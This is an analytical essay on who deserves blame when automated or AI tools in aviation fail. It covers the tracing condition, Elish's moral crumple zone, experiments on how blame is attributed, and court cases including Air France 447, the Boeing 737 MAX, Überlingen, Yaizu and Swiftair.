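An organisation can't satisfy the tracing condition just by naming an overseer. Suppose a controller's job description makes the controller responsible for a tool's errors, but the only training was a morning learning the controls. The controller knows who will be blamed for errors but doesn't know when the tool is likely to fail. The maker's engineers know its weaknesses but assume that its errors are the controller's responsibility. The condition isn't met, because neither the controller nor the engineers have both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility.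 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version of this case, in which programmers know a weapon's limits and commanders overestimate it, and conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

A controller overseeing an AI tool needs to know which kinds of traffic the tool has learned from, how it tends to fail and whether its display looks different when it does, but doesn't need to understand every parameter of its neural network. An employer can teach controllers what they need to know if the tool's maker has found it out.

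The person who meets the tracing condition could also be someone other than the overseer, such as an engineering manager who understands the tool and accepts responsibility for putting it into service. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot should check beforehand that the system will allow them to do their duty, but has to rely on designers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that check. If one of these people failed to do their part and the pilot couldn't have known, responsibility may trace back to whoever failed. Designers therefore also have a duty to make systems reasonably easy for users to check.

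### A tool that meets unfamiliar traffic

Suppose a conflict-detection tool was trained on three years of traffic in one sector, where departing aircraft nearly always level off below the arrivals. Then a military exercise closes the neighbouring airspace for a day, and departures have to climb through the arrivals. The service provider has known about the closure for three weeks.

The tool predicts that one of the departures will level off as usual, so it gives no alert. The aircraft keeps climbing and passes three nautical miles from an arrival at the same altitude, when the required minimum is five. No one is hurt. Like the classifier that detected snow, the tool has learned a pattern that usually went with the right answer.

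| Party | What it could have foreseen | What it could not have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Some traffic would be unlike the training data, and the tool might then miss conflicts | This particular closure |
| Service provider | The closure would send departures through the arrivals | How the tool would respond, unless the provider tested it or asked the maker |
| Regulator | A trained tool would need stated limits and a plan for traffic outside them | The local traffic on that day |
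| Controller | Traffic would be unusual, if the briefing mentioned the closure | The tool had no examples of such traffic, unless someone had explained this |

No one could have predicted the missed alert just by looking at the tool's parameters. But the service provider knew about the tool and the closure, and had three weeks to run simulated traffic through the tool. It could also have added staff or told controllers not to rely on the tool that day. If it did none of these things, it is probably most at fault.

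The maker is also at fault if it never examined which traffic patterns were missing from its data, or if it knew and didn't tell the provider. It could have added a warning for traffic unlike anything in the training data. The regulator shares the blame if it approved the tool without asking about the tool's limits.

Whether the controller is to blame depends on what the job required and how much time the controller had. If the tool only supplements the controller's own scan of the radar, and the two aircraft were visibly converging for four minutes, the controller should probably have noticed. If the provider has given the tool the task of finding conflicts, and the controller had forty seconds in a busy sector, the controller deserves no blame. If the maker had documented the weakness and the provider had told the controller to watch for exactly this conflict, a controller who had time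 to do so but didn't might be the only one at fault.

In most versions of the case, then, someone is to blame, even when the maker and the controller each assumed the other would deal with unusual traffic. Perhaps no one met the tracing condition, but the provider could have made sure that someone did, and its failure to do so is itself a fault.

Now suppose there was no planned closure. A thunderstorm and a radar failure at a neighbouring centre create the new pattern within ten minutes. The maker had tested the tool on a wide range of simulated traffic and explained its limits. Its warning for unfamiliar traffic worked in every test but does not go off this time, because each aircraft looks normal on its own. The provider had trained its controllers well, the regulator had examined all of this, and the controller did everything there was time to do.

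No one is to blame for that loss of separation, so Matthias was right that such cases are possible. But the provider must still explain what happened, and the maker must find out why neither the tool nor its warning worked. If people had been injured, strict liability could have compensated them without proof of fault. After the investigation, the maker and the provider know about the pattern. If the tool misses it again a year later because neither acted, they can no longer say that it was unforeseeable.

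## Why blame tends to fall on the nearest person

Even when nobody deserves blame for an accident, people usually blame somebody. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany in which participants held a military team of a human and a robot about as responsible as a team of two humans. So in practice people seldom fail to assign blame, but they may blame someone who doesn't deserve it.

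### Elish's moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest person may take most of the moral and legal blame, despite having had little control over what the system did. The paper compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which folds up in a crash to absorb the force and protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the person's expense.

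A moral crumple zone differs from a responsibility gap, in which no one seems to deserve blame, because one person gets the blame while others with as much control, or more, avoid it. Elish thought that people may absorb blame when a gap arises, but they can also absorb it when there is no gap. For instance, a service provider that ignored three weeks' notice of an airspace closure could still blame the controller on duty.

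Elish's two main cases involve conventional automation. One is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which American headlines focused on the pilots. The other is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but control room staff had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that a clogged pipe involved in the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and that managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

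Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. A technician's rapid typing triggered the fault, yet the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known that anything was wrong, and the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. Air crashes fit this description because they make the news within hours, while investigations can take years.

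### Pilots and autopilots in the United States

Elish developed the idea from earlier work on aviation, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), which traced how Americans assigned responsibility as autopilots spread. Newspapers were enthusiastic early on, and a 1916 headline announced a device that made aircraft "foolproof". When a US military aircraft crossed the Atlantic automatically in 1947, *Time* called its equipment "the Brain" and reported that the crew played cards and read books.

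Elish and Hwang found that courts fitted autopilots into existing law with little disruption, and that makers rarely lost lawsuits over crashes. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiff argued that the crew had accidentally switched off the autopilot because a switch had no guard. The court sided with the autopilot's maker, whose manual had warned about the switch. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aircraft crashed in the turbulent wake of an airliner, and the court blamed the pilot for not using the autopilot. A jury did find against Piper Aircraft in another case, but the plaintiff had unusually good evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned, of a kind that crashes tend to destroy.

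These cases are weaker evidence of unfairness to pilots than the paper's title suggests. The pilot in *Klein* was flying without the autopilot, so it didn't mislead him. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), an autopilot malfunction injured a passenger, and an appeals court required the airline, not the pilot, to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. The cases are better evidence that manufacturers seldom paid than that individual pilots paid in their place.

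Elish and Hwang also examined accident investigations. After both engines of an airliner failed in 1934, officials named pilot error as the probable cause because the pilot had not tried the right fuel tank. They noted in the same report that the fuel gauge was faulty and that supervisors had never established how much fuel the aircraft used. Crew error was still the official cause of most US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990. This alone doesn't prove bias, since human error would cause a growing share of accidents as engines became more reliable, even if pilots were also improving.

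### What draws blame to the overseer

The overseer is usually the last person who could have prevented the accident, so people can easily imagine them acting differently. ACSH's *The Illusion of Control*, a commentary on research into vehicles with a manual mode, explains that people blame someone more if they can picture a different action that would have changed the outcome. A controller telling an aircraft to turn is much easier to picture than an engineer choosing different training data three years earlier.

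However, being human may attract more blame than acting last. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants gave more causal responsibility to the component closer to the harm when both were parts of an AI system. But when a person had even slight control over the system, participants tended to see that person as a significant cause.

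The overseer is also more visible than the people who designed the system. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and television stations repeatedly showed footage of the backup driver looking down just before the impact. The day after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that she wouldn't rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. They also reported that the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled whenever that software was driving, but there was no footage of anyone making that decision.

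Hindsight makes the overseer's error look obvious. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. An investigator who replays a radar recording after a collision knows which two aircraft to watch, but the controller saw them among twenty others. If a controller's doubts about a tool are wrong 100 times for every time they are right, dismissing the next one may be sensible, but after a collision it looks like ignoring a warning.

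Finally, other parties benefit from a finding of human error. Elish and Hwang call pilot error "the most convenient explanation for all parties except the pilot". An airline can retrain or dismiss one pilot more cheaply than it can change its staffing, and the manufacturer avoids an expensive redesign.

Technical standards can shift blame onto the pilot without anyone intending it. FAA guidance from 2011 on small aircraft assumes that a pilot will start to correct an autopilot malfunction three seconds after recognising it in cruise, or one second after recognising it during an approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported these times. If a pilot takes four seconds and crashes, the autopilot has met its standard, so the pilot looks like the only part of the system that failed.

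### Experiments with cars

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people are biased in this way. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a standby driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In the most relevant scenarios, the main driver made a mistake, the standby driver failed to intervene, and a pedestrian died. Participants rated each driver on a 100-point scale.

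| Study | Participants | Scenario | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Both drivers fail to avoid a pedestrian | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Same as study 1 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Both drivers fail to swerve from five pedestrians towards one | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Both drivers err, told as a newspaper story | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Same as study 4 | 2.6 |

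The ratings in the first three studies combine blame with causal responsibility. Participants blamed the human more than the machine in every study, but the difference was less than three points in the representative sample, where the machine's rating was about 66. Awad and colleagues warn that juries might let carmakers off too lightly. The small difference in the largest study makes this risk less worrying than the early results suggested.

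In Study 1, participants gave a machine that was the main driver 68 points of blame when another machine was on standby, but 57 for the same mistake when a human was on standby. Replacing the standby machine with a human therefore reduced the main driver's blame by 11 points.

Acting last had no consistent effect on blame. The standby driver received about seven points less blame than the main driver in study 2, but there was no significant difference in studies 4 and 5. When only one driver made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine.

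In these scenarios, it is unclear whether the human had a real chance to prevent the crash. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) varied this in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They told 250 people about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time and then suddenly asked its driver to take over. The driver failed and the car crashed. In some versions the driver had been paying attention, while in others the driver had been using the entertainment system or daydreaming about dinner or a holiday.

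Participants understood that distraction made drivers less aware and less able to avoid the crash. Yet they rated distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, and whether the driver had chosen the distraction made no significant difference. Overall, they rated the driver's responsibility about 65 points above the car's and 56 above the manufacturer's.

Participants judged drivers whose minds wandered as harshly as drivers who decided to read the news, which is surprising because people can't fully control their attention during long, uneventful monitoring. But Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense that included causing the crash and having a duty to prevent it. Some participants may have meant that watching the road was the driver's job, not that the driver deserved that much blame.

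### Studies of controllers, teams and advice

At least one similar experiment has covered air traffic control. In *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 988 people in the UK. Each participant considered both air traffic control and driving under one of three arrangements, and rated how much they would blame the human and the AI for a failure.

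| Role of the AI | Role of the human | Who received more blame |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that analyses information | Makes the decisions | AI |
| "Trainee" that acts under supervision | Supervises | Human |
| "Manager" in control of everything | Does not intervene | AI |

The pattern was the same for controllers and drivers. It suggests that the public would be fairly lenient towards people who use planning tools such as SMART and Flyways, which only give advice, but more likely to blame overseers once systems act under their supervision. The word "trainee" may have exaggerated this effect, because people expect a supervisor to answer for a trainee. Participants rated only the human and the AI, so the results don't show how much they would have blamed the employer or the system's maker.

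Software can't pay damages, so a court can't leave blame with an AI system. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studies how mock jurors divide fault before and after researchers remove the AI as an option, and calls the resulting shift "blame leakage." People who blame the software may therefore end up blaming the overseer.

Overseers may also blame themselves. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people about mistakes by two-member teams that processed bank loans. Nothing in the scenarios indicated which member was at fault. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person, apparently because they thought the AI had less autonomy. They did so even when they imagined being that human. An investigator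 should therefore be careful about treating a controller's "I should have caught it" as an admission of fault.

Whether advice comes from an AI or a person seems to make little difference to how people assign responsibility. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed selfish advice, and shifted only about two points less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one.

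### How far the findings apply to aviation

Other research suggests that people do consider how much control a person had. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews studies in which people held humans less responsible as vehicles became more automated, partly because they saw that the humans had less control. Responsibility may then move to makers and operating organisations. But people have also held occupants of fully automated cars responsible, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee the danger.

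These findings are easier to reconcile with those of Beckers and colleagues if blame depends on a visible means of control. People tend to blame the vehicle or its maker when a car has no steering wheel or override button, but they tend to blame the driver when it has one, even if there was no time to use it. Overseers in aviation nearly always have an override. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to give overseers "pseudo-choices", such as an option to reject every action when doing so can't prevent the harm. An outsider could mistake such an option for control.

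*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no bias against humans. Participants blamed whichever party had violated a norm, human or machine. This doesn't necessarily make the blame fair, because the norm may be unreasonable. If an airline's manual requires pilots to monitor a display continuously for six hours, every pilot will violate it, and the public will see that as a pilot breaking the rules.

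People sometimes blame the machine instead. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found that people who perceived a mind in an AI system were more likely to blame it, and warned that AI could become a scapegoat. This could protect a careless company as well as a careless overseer.

Nearly all these participants were members of the public who read short, invented stories. Their views matter for press coverage and juries, but aviation also has professional investigators with recordings, technical knowledge and months to work. People in the industry may also be more lenient. Few of the professionals EASA surveyed held the human planner responsible, though that planner had no stated duty to check the AI.

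Professional status could make the public either harsher or more lenient toward controllers. In a smaller survey by Mei and colleagues, people thought that controllers needed more experience than drivers and that the stakes in their work were higher, so the public may be less forgiving of a controller's mistake. But a driver usually chooses the car, whereas a controller's employer chooses the software, which makes it easier to see that the employer shares responsibility.

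### A test for deserved blame

People can also use the term "moral crumple zone" to excuse real carelessness. Police concluded that the Uber driver had probably been streaming a television show. If so, she made a choice that most people in her position could have avoided, and the faulty software doesn't excuse it. But Uber's decisions still mattered, and the police chief's early remarks drew attention away from them.

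To tell deserved blame from a moral crumple zone, investigators need to answer two separate questions:

1. Would most qualified overseers have caught the error with the same display, training, workload and time?
2. Has anyone examined the decisions of the maker, the operating organisation and the regulator as closely as the overseer's?

| | Others' decisions examined | Others' decisions ignored |
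|---|---|---|
| Most overseers would have caught the error | The overseer probably deserves blame, and so does anyone else found at fault | The overseer probably deserves blame, but may also be taking other people's share |
| Most overseers would have missed the error | The overseer probably deserves no blame | Blaming the overseer creates a moral crumple zone |

An airline can investigate the first question by putting other pilots through the same situation in a simulator without telling them what will happen. This reduces hindsight bias, because those pilots don't know which instrument will matter. But pilots in a simulator expect trouble, so they will probably catch more errors than they would on an ordinary flight. So if most of them still miss the error, that is strong evidence in favour of the pilot who missed it on the real flight.

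Even if most controllers would have missed the same error, the one who missed it may still be at fault, because a whole workforce can have a bad habit. If every controller at a centre skips the same required check, most of them will miss the error, although each could have done the check. Investigators should then ask why everyone skips it. The controllers may be complacent, or their managers may have scheduled so much traffic that nobody has time.

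The test is also useful before an accident. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, Elish said regulators should consider whether a system's design sets people up for failure or success. Before introducing a tool, a service provider could insert the tool's known errors into simulated shifts. If most controllers miss them, the provider knows it needs another safeguard, and it can't later claim that an attentive controller would have noticed.

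## What courts have decided after accidents with automated systems

The best-known prosecutions over air accidents involving automated systems all concern conventional automation, not machine learning. Their outcomes depended partly on whether the people who had designed the equipment, trained the staff or planned the shift were still responsible when a pilot or controller made a mistake in the last few minutes. Lawyers would argue over the same question if a machine-learning system misled its overseer.

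### The crash of Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew. The Airbus A330 had been cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet. The captain had left two copilots at the controls when ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, external tubes that measure the aircraft's speed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a backup mode with less protection against a stall, a loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

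The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, but neither copilot mentioned it. The warning then became misleading. It stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the software treated its measurements as invalid whenever the indicated speed fell below 60 knots. When the copilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right response, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back. The captain returned to the cockpit, but none of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the water about four and a half minutes after the probes iced up.

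France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its findings three years later. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the list of causes, which starts with the iced probes and includes "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The investigators also criticised the crew's training and communication, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), but they focused mainly on the pilots' actions. The BEA's *Final Report* (2012) states on its opening page that the bureau investigates only to improve safety, not to decide who was to blame.

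Trevidic (2015), in *Crash du Rio-Paris*, reports that Airbus asked for a second expert study of the crash, which blamed the crew's "inappropriate reaction". Air France and the main association of victims' families contested the study, and an appeal court annulled it because of a procedural error. Airbus had more to gain than Air France from a finding of crew error, because Air France had employed and trained the pilots.

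### The acquittal and the convictions

Investigating judges dropped the case against Airbus and Air France over the Rio-Paris crash in 2019, but an appeal court sent it to trial two years later. In April 2023, a Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. According to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), the judge nevertheless listed four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France. Airbus had not ensured that the suspect type of probe was replaced after earlier incidents, and had missed a pattern in reports from several airlines. Its cockpit display gave the pilots less detail about the failure than the aircraft was sending to engineers on the ground. Air France had not reminded its pilots of the earlier incidents.

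The court acquitted both companies because it could not establish a definite link between these failures and the crash. "A probable causal link isn't sufficient to characterize an offense," the judge said. They remained liable for the damage under civil law.

Prosecutors appealed against the acquittal, although they had recommended it, and asked for the maximum fines at a second trial in late 2025. On May 21, 2026, the Paris court of appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the most the law allows. The court also published a list of the faults it had found.

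| Company | Fault | Why the court thought it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | The cockpit display gave no message explaining the origin of the failure | A general message in the first few seconds would have enabled the crew to react properly |
| Airbus | It had not introduced a stall-recovery procedure | The procedure would have enabled the crew to react properly, and experts thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet |
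| Airbus | It rated the failure of the probes as "major" when it should have been "hazardous" | The lower rating kept EASA from ordering changes to procedures and training, and kept the aircraft in service |
| Airbus | It did not properly inform airlines | Its silence and delays held up decisions about training |
| Air France | Its training was missing or unsuitable | The crew were not prepared for the situation they met |
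| Air France | It made poor use of its crews' reports of icing incidents in 2008 and 2009 | Pilots did not receive information they needed to cope with the failure |

The court concluded that each of the six faults had contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to the situation that led to the deaths. Airbus had argued that the pilots' mistakes broke the chain of causation, so that only those mistakes had caused the crash. The court rejected this argument because it found that Airbus's own faults ruled it out and that the evidence did not support it.

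The two courts agreed on much of what the companies had done wrong, but not on whether it had certainly made a difference. Suppose proper training would have enabled nine crews in ten to recover from the stall. The lack of training then probably caused the deaths, but not certainly, because this crew might have been the one in ten that would have failed anyway. A court that requires certainty about how a crew would have reacted will rarely convict a manufacturer or an airline, since the effect of their decisions nearly always depends on what a pilot does next. The appeal court put more weight on whether the companies had certainly helped to create the situation the crew faced. It also found that a better message or procedure would have enabled the crew to handle that situation.

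One part of the causal argument would be easier to test with a machine-learning system. If an air traffic service had recorded the inputs to a tool that missed a conflict, engineers could feed them to a corrected version and see whether it detected the conflict. They couldn't run the same test on the controller, who already knows what happened, so the hardest part of the argument would remain untested.

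Neither conviction is final, because both companies appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, which reviews points of law and does not rehear the evidence. Airbus (2026) objects that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' own earlier submissions. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), Air France pointed out that courts had already ruled out its criminal liability twice. No decision had been reported by early December 2026. A lawyer for the families has said the case could go to a third full trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

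### How French law treats indirect causes

Under Article 121-3 of the French Criminal Code, people can be guilty of certain offences, including involuntary manslaughter, through carelessness. Prosecutors must show that the accused did not take normal care. Courts are to consider the person's role, capacities and powers, and "the means then available to him", in the translation in Legislationline's *Penal Code*. An overseer could therefore argue that nobody could have done more with the same display and the same few seconds.

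The article also distinguishes people who cause harm directly from those who help create the situation in which it happens or who fail to prevent it. The distinction applies only to individuals.

| Accused | Direct cause | Indirect cause |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Ordinary negligence is enough | Prosecutors must prove either a manifestly deliberate breach of a specific safety rule, or a clear fault that exposed others to a particularly serious risk of which the person must have been aware |
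| Company | Ordinary negligence is enough | Ordinary negligence is enough |

Ruet (2001), in *La responsabilité pénale pour faute d'imprudence après la loi n°2000-647*, explains that parliament introduced the higher standard in 2000 mainly to protect public decision-makers, especially local elected officials. But the rule applies to everyone, including business managers and manufacturers' staff. A pilot who puts an aircraft into a stall would probably count as a direct cause of the crash, while the manager who cut the pilot's training would be an indirect one. The same degree of carelessness could therefore be a crime for the pilot but not for the manager.

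Ruet doubts that it is fair for the law to punish a clumsy act more readily than a negligent failure to supervise. She gives the example of a worker on a machine without a safety guard. The missing guard makes an injury very likely, and a colleague's slip may only trigger it. Similarly, a manufacturer that supplies an unreliable alert may do more to cause a collision than the controller who dismisses it.

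Holding companies liable partly makes up for the gentler treatment of managers. According to Ruet, lawmakers deliberately left companies open to prosecution for ordinary negligence that would no longer be enough to convict an individual. The Paris court could therefore convict Airbus and Air France without finding that any particular engineer or manager had committed a serious fault. This approach gives legal form to the idea that an organisation can be at fault when each of its members did only a little wrong.

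However, Article 121-2 exempts the state from criminal liability, and French air traffic controllers work for a directorate of the state's civil aviation authority. If a controller missed a conflict because the directorate had introduced a poor tool, prosecutors could charge the controller or the tool's maker, but not the employer. They could charge the directorate's managers only by meeting the higher standard for indirect causes.

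### Swiftair and the duty to train

French courts have also convicted other airlines. In 2022, one found Yemenia guilty over a 2009 crash that killed 152 people (Aviación al Día, *French court fines Yemenia Airways for 2009 crash*, 2022). On September 28, 2026, a Paris court convicted Swiftair, a Spanish airline whose MD-83 crashed in the Sahel in July 2014 while flying for Air Algérie. All 116 people on board died (France-Guyane, *Ouagadougou-Alger*, 2026). The court imposed the maximum fine of €225,000, as prosecutors had requested (allAfrica, *Crash d'Air Algérie en 2014*, 2026).

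Ice had blocked sensors that measure the engines' power. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, used the false readings and set it too low. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold altitude until the aircraft stalled. This resembles Bainbridge's example of an autopilot that hides a build-up of ice until it can no longer compensate. The crew had not switched on the engines' anti-icing system, which would have prevented the false readings.

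Investigating judges had sent Swiftair to trial over how it trained the crew. If the conviction stands, it suggests that an airline can be guilty even when its pilots leave out a step that any qualified pilot should know, such as switching on the anti-icing system, and then fail to recognise what the automation is doing as a result. An airline that introduces a machine-learning system would presumably have to show pilots how the system fails, as well as how to use it.

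### Whether "solely and entirely responsible" goes too far

The appeal court described Airbus and Air France as "solely and entirely responsible for the crash", according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). The pilots' union SNPL, a civil party in the case, welcomed the judgment. The union says in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) that it had always considered it unacceptable to place sole responsibility on the pilots. But if it is wrong to assume that the pilots alone were responsible, the same objection applies to holding the companies solely responsible.

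The phrase makes more sense as a statement about blame than about causes. As a claim about causes it is false, because the copilot's control inputs were among the causes of the stall, and the court did not rule out that the pilots had made errors. On blame, the presiding judge said the pilots had gone as far as their abilities allowed, and that "nothing can be held against them". If the crew made mistakes because Air France had not trained them for the failure and Airbus had not explained it, they lacked a fair opportunity to avoid the crash.

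Several crews lost their speed readings to ice in 2008 and 2009 without crashing, which is evidence that the crew of Air France 447 could have reacted better. But that crew were flying at night in a storm, and their stall warning stopped when they made the stall worse. Airbus had every reason to point out the pilots' mistakes at the trial, so a lack of criticism does not explain why the court cleared the crew.

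The word "solely" is harder to defend with regard to the regulator. According to the investigators' report, quoted by AVweb, EASA had analysed the icing incidents and "confirmed the severity of the failure", but decided not to make airlines change the probes. The appeal court blamed Airbus's low rating of the failure for EASA's lack of action on procedures and training. Airbus may well have made it harder for EASA to act, but EASA had studied the problem itself and could also have done more. Thales, which made the probes, was not on trial either. A criminal court can convict only the parties that prosecutors bring before it, and its judgment is weak evidence about anyone else's responsibility.

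To convict the companies under French law, the court only had to find that each had been negligent and that its negligence had certainly contributed to the deaths. Both findings could be true even if the pilots and EASA were also partly at fault, so the convictions don't depend on the word "solely".

### Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, both on Boeing 737 MAX airliners, crashed and killed a total of 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle. This activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals before the first crash.

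When Boeing assessed the aircraft for certification, it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted nose-down movement within about four seconds, in line with federal guidance. In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board had found that Boeing's tests of MCAS left out the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off, which the crews of both flights had to deal with at the same time. Boeing had therefore relied on pilots as a safeguard without checking whether they could do the job in realistic conditions.

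Early criticism still fell on the crews. In April 2019, Boeing's chief executive said that pilots had not always completely followed the procedures. The next month, the senior Republican on the House committee said that pilots trained in the United States could have handled the situation. Indonesian investigators found errors by the Lion Air crew and maintenance staff, but listed these alongside the design of MCAS and the assumptions behind it.

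US prosecutors never charged anyone with causing the deaths. In January 2021, they charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that it had deceived regulators about MCAS, but agreed at the same time to defer the prosecution (Department of Justice, *United States v. Boeing Company*). The only individual they prosecuted was Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the aircraft, whom a jury acquitted of fraud in 2022.

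The criminal case against Boeing ended without a trial. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected a proposed plea agreement in December 2024. The following May, the government agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families and safety measures, according to PBS's *Boeing won't face criminal charge over 737 Max crashes that killed hundreds* (2025). O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no power to refuse, although he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability". The families challenged the dismissal and lost in the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, which held that the law on crime victims' rights does not give victims an unlimited right to appeal against a dismissal (Insurance Journal, 2026).

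In 2022, O'Connor had to decide whether the dead passengers were legally victims of Boeing's alleged crime. He concluded that they would not have died without the deception, because the FAA would have required more training about MCAS and properly trained pilots could have responded to it. His reasoning depended on how pilots would have reacted, which the Paris court considered too uncertain in 2023. His ruling settled the families' rights in the case but did not decide whether Boeing was guilty.

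### Überlingen and Yaizu

In the Überlingen collision of 2002, one crew followed the controller's instructions and the other followed their collision-avoidance system. The controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before the aircraft collided. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a night-time practice that managers at Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation provider, had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual alert on his radar display. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the conflict and tried to call him, but could not get through.

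In 2004, a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision killed the controller. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four of eight Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted the others. Three managers received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth employee was fined. The case against them concerned how they had organised the night shift and the maintenance work. The court did not accept that the controller's late instruction excused those who had left him alone with degraded equipment.

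Japanese courts dealt with a very similar event differently. On January 31, 2001, a trainee controller saw two Japan Airlines aircraft converging near the city of Yaizu. He meant to tell a DC-10 to descend, but used the flight number of the other aircraft, a Boeing 747. His supervisor did not notice. The collision-avoidance systems then issued instructions for the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller's instruction and the DC-10's crew followed their system's, so both aircraft descended. At the last moment the 747's captain saw the DC-10 and dived beneath it, injuring about 100 people on the 747.

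Prosecutors charged the trainee and the supervisor with professional negligence. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2006, but the High Court convicted both in 2008 and gave them suspended prison sentences. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2010, with one justice dissenting. The defence had blamed the near-collision on the captain's decision to ignore his system's instruction to climb. The majority found that his decision was not abnormal, because the controller's instruction had strongly influenced it, and that it therefore did not break the causal link between the wrong flight number and the injuries.

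The Paris appeal court used much the same reasoning in 2026. In both cases, a later mistake did not clear those whose earlier fault had led to it, which counted against the companies in Paris and the controllers in Tokyo. The principle therefore doesn't inherently favour overseers. A controller who gives a pilot a bad instruction can't use the pilot's reaction as an excuse, because the controller's fault came first. But if a misleading tool led to the instruction, the controller could apply the same principle to the tool's maker.

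At both Yaizu and Überlingen, the collision-avoidance systems gave correct instructions, so neither was a case of an overseer failing to catch a machine's error. The problem was that controllers could not see those instructions on their displays, and international rules were unclear about whether pilots should follow the system or the controller. The near-collision at Yaizu had exposed this danger seventeen months before Überlingen. The bodies that wrote the rules could therefore also have prevented the second accident, but no court tried them.

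### Who was convicted, and why

| Case | Whom prosecutors charged | Alleged link to the harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Maker and airline | Poor information and training left the crew unable to handle the failure | Acquittals in 2023, convictions in 2026, appeals pending |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Maker and one of its pilots | The charges concerned deception, not the deaths | Charge against Boeing dismissed, pilot acquitted |
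| Überlingen | Eight employees of the air navigation provider | Poor staffing and maintenance planning left one controller without help | Four convictions |
| Yaizu | Trainee controller and supervisor | A wrong flight number led a captain to descend | Acquittals, then convictions upheld in 2010 |
| Swiftair | Airline | Poor training left the crew unprepared | Conviction in 2026 |

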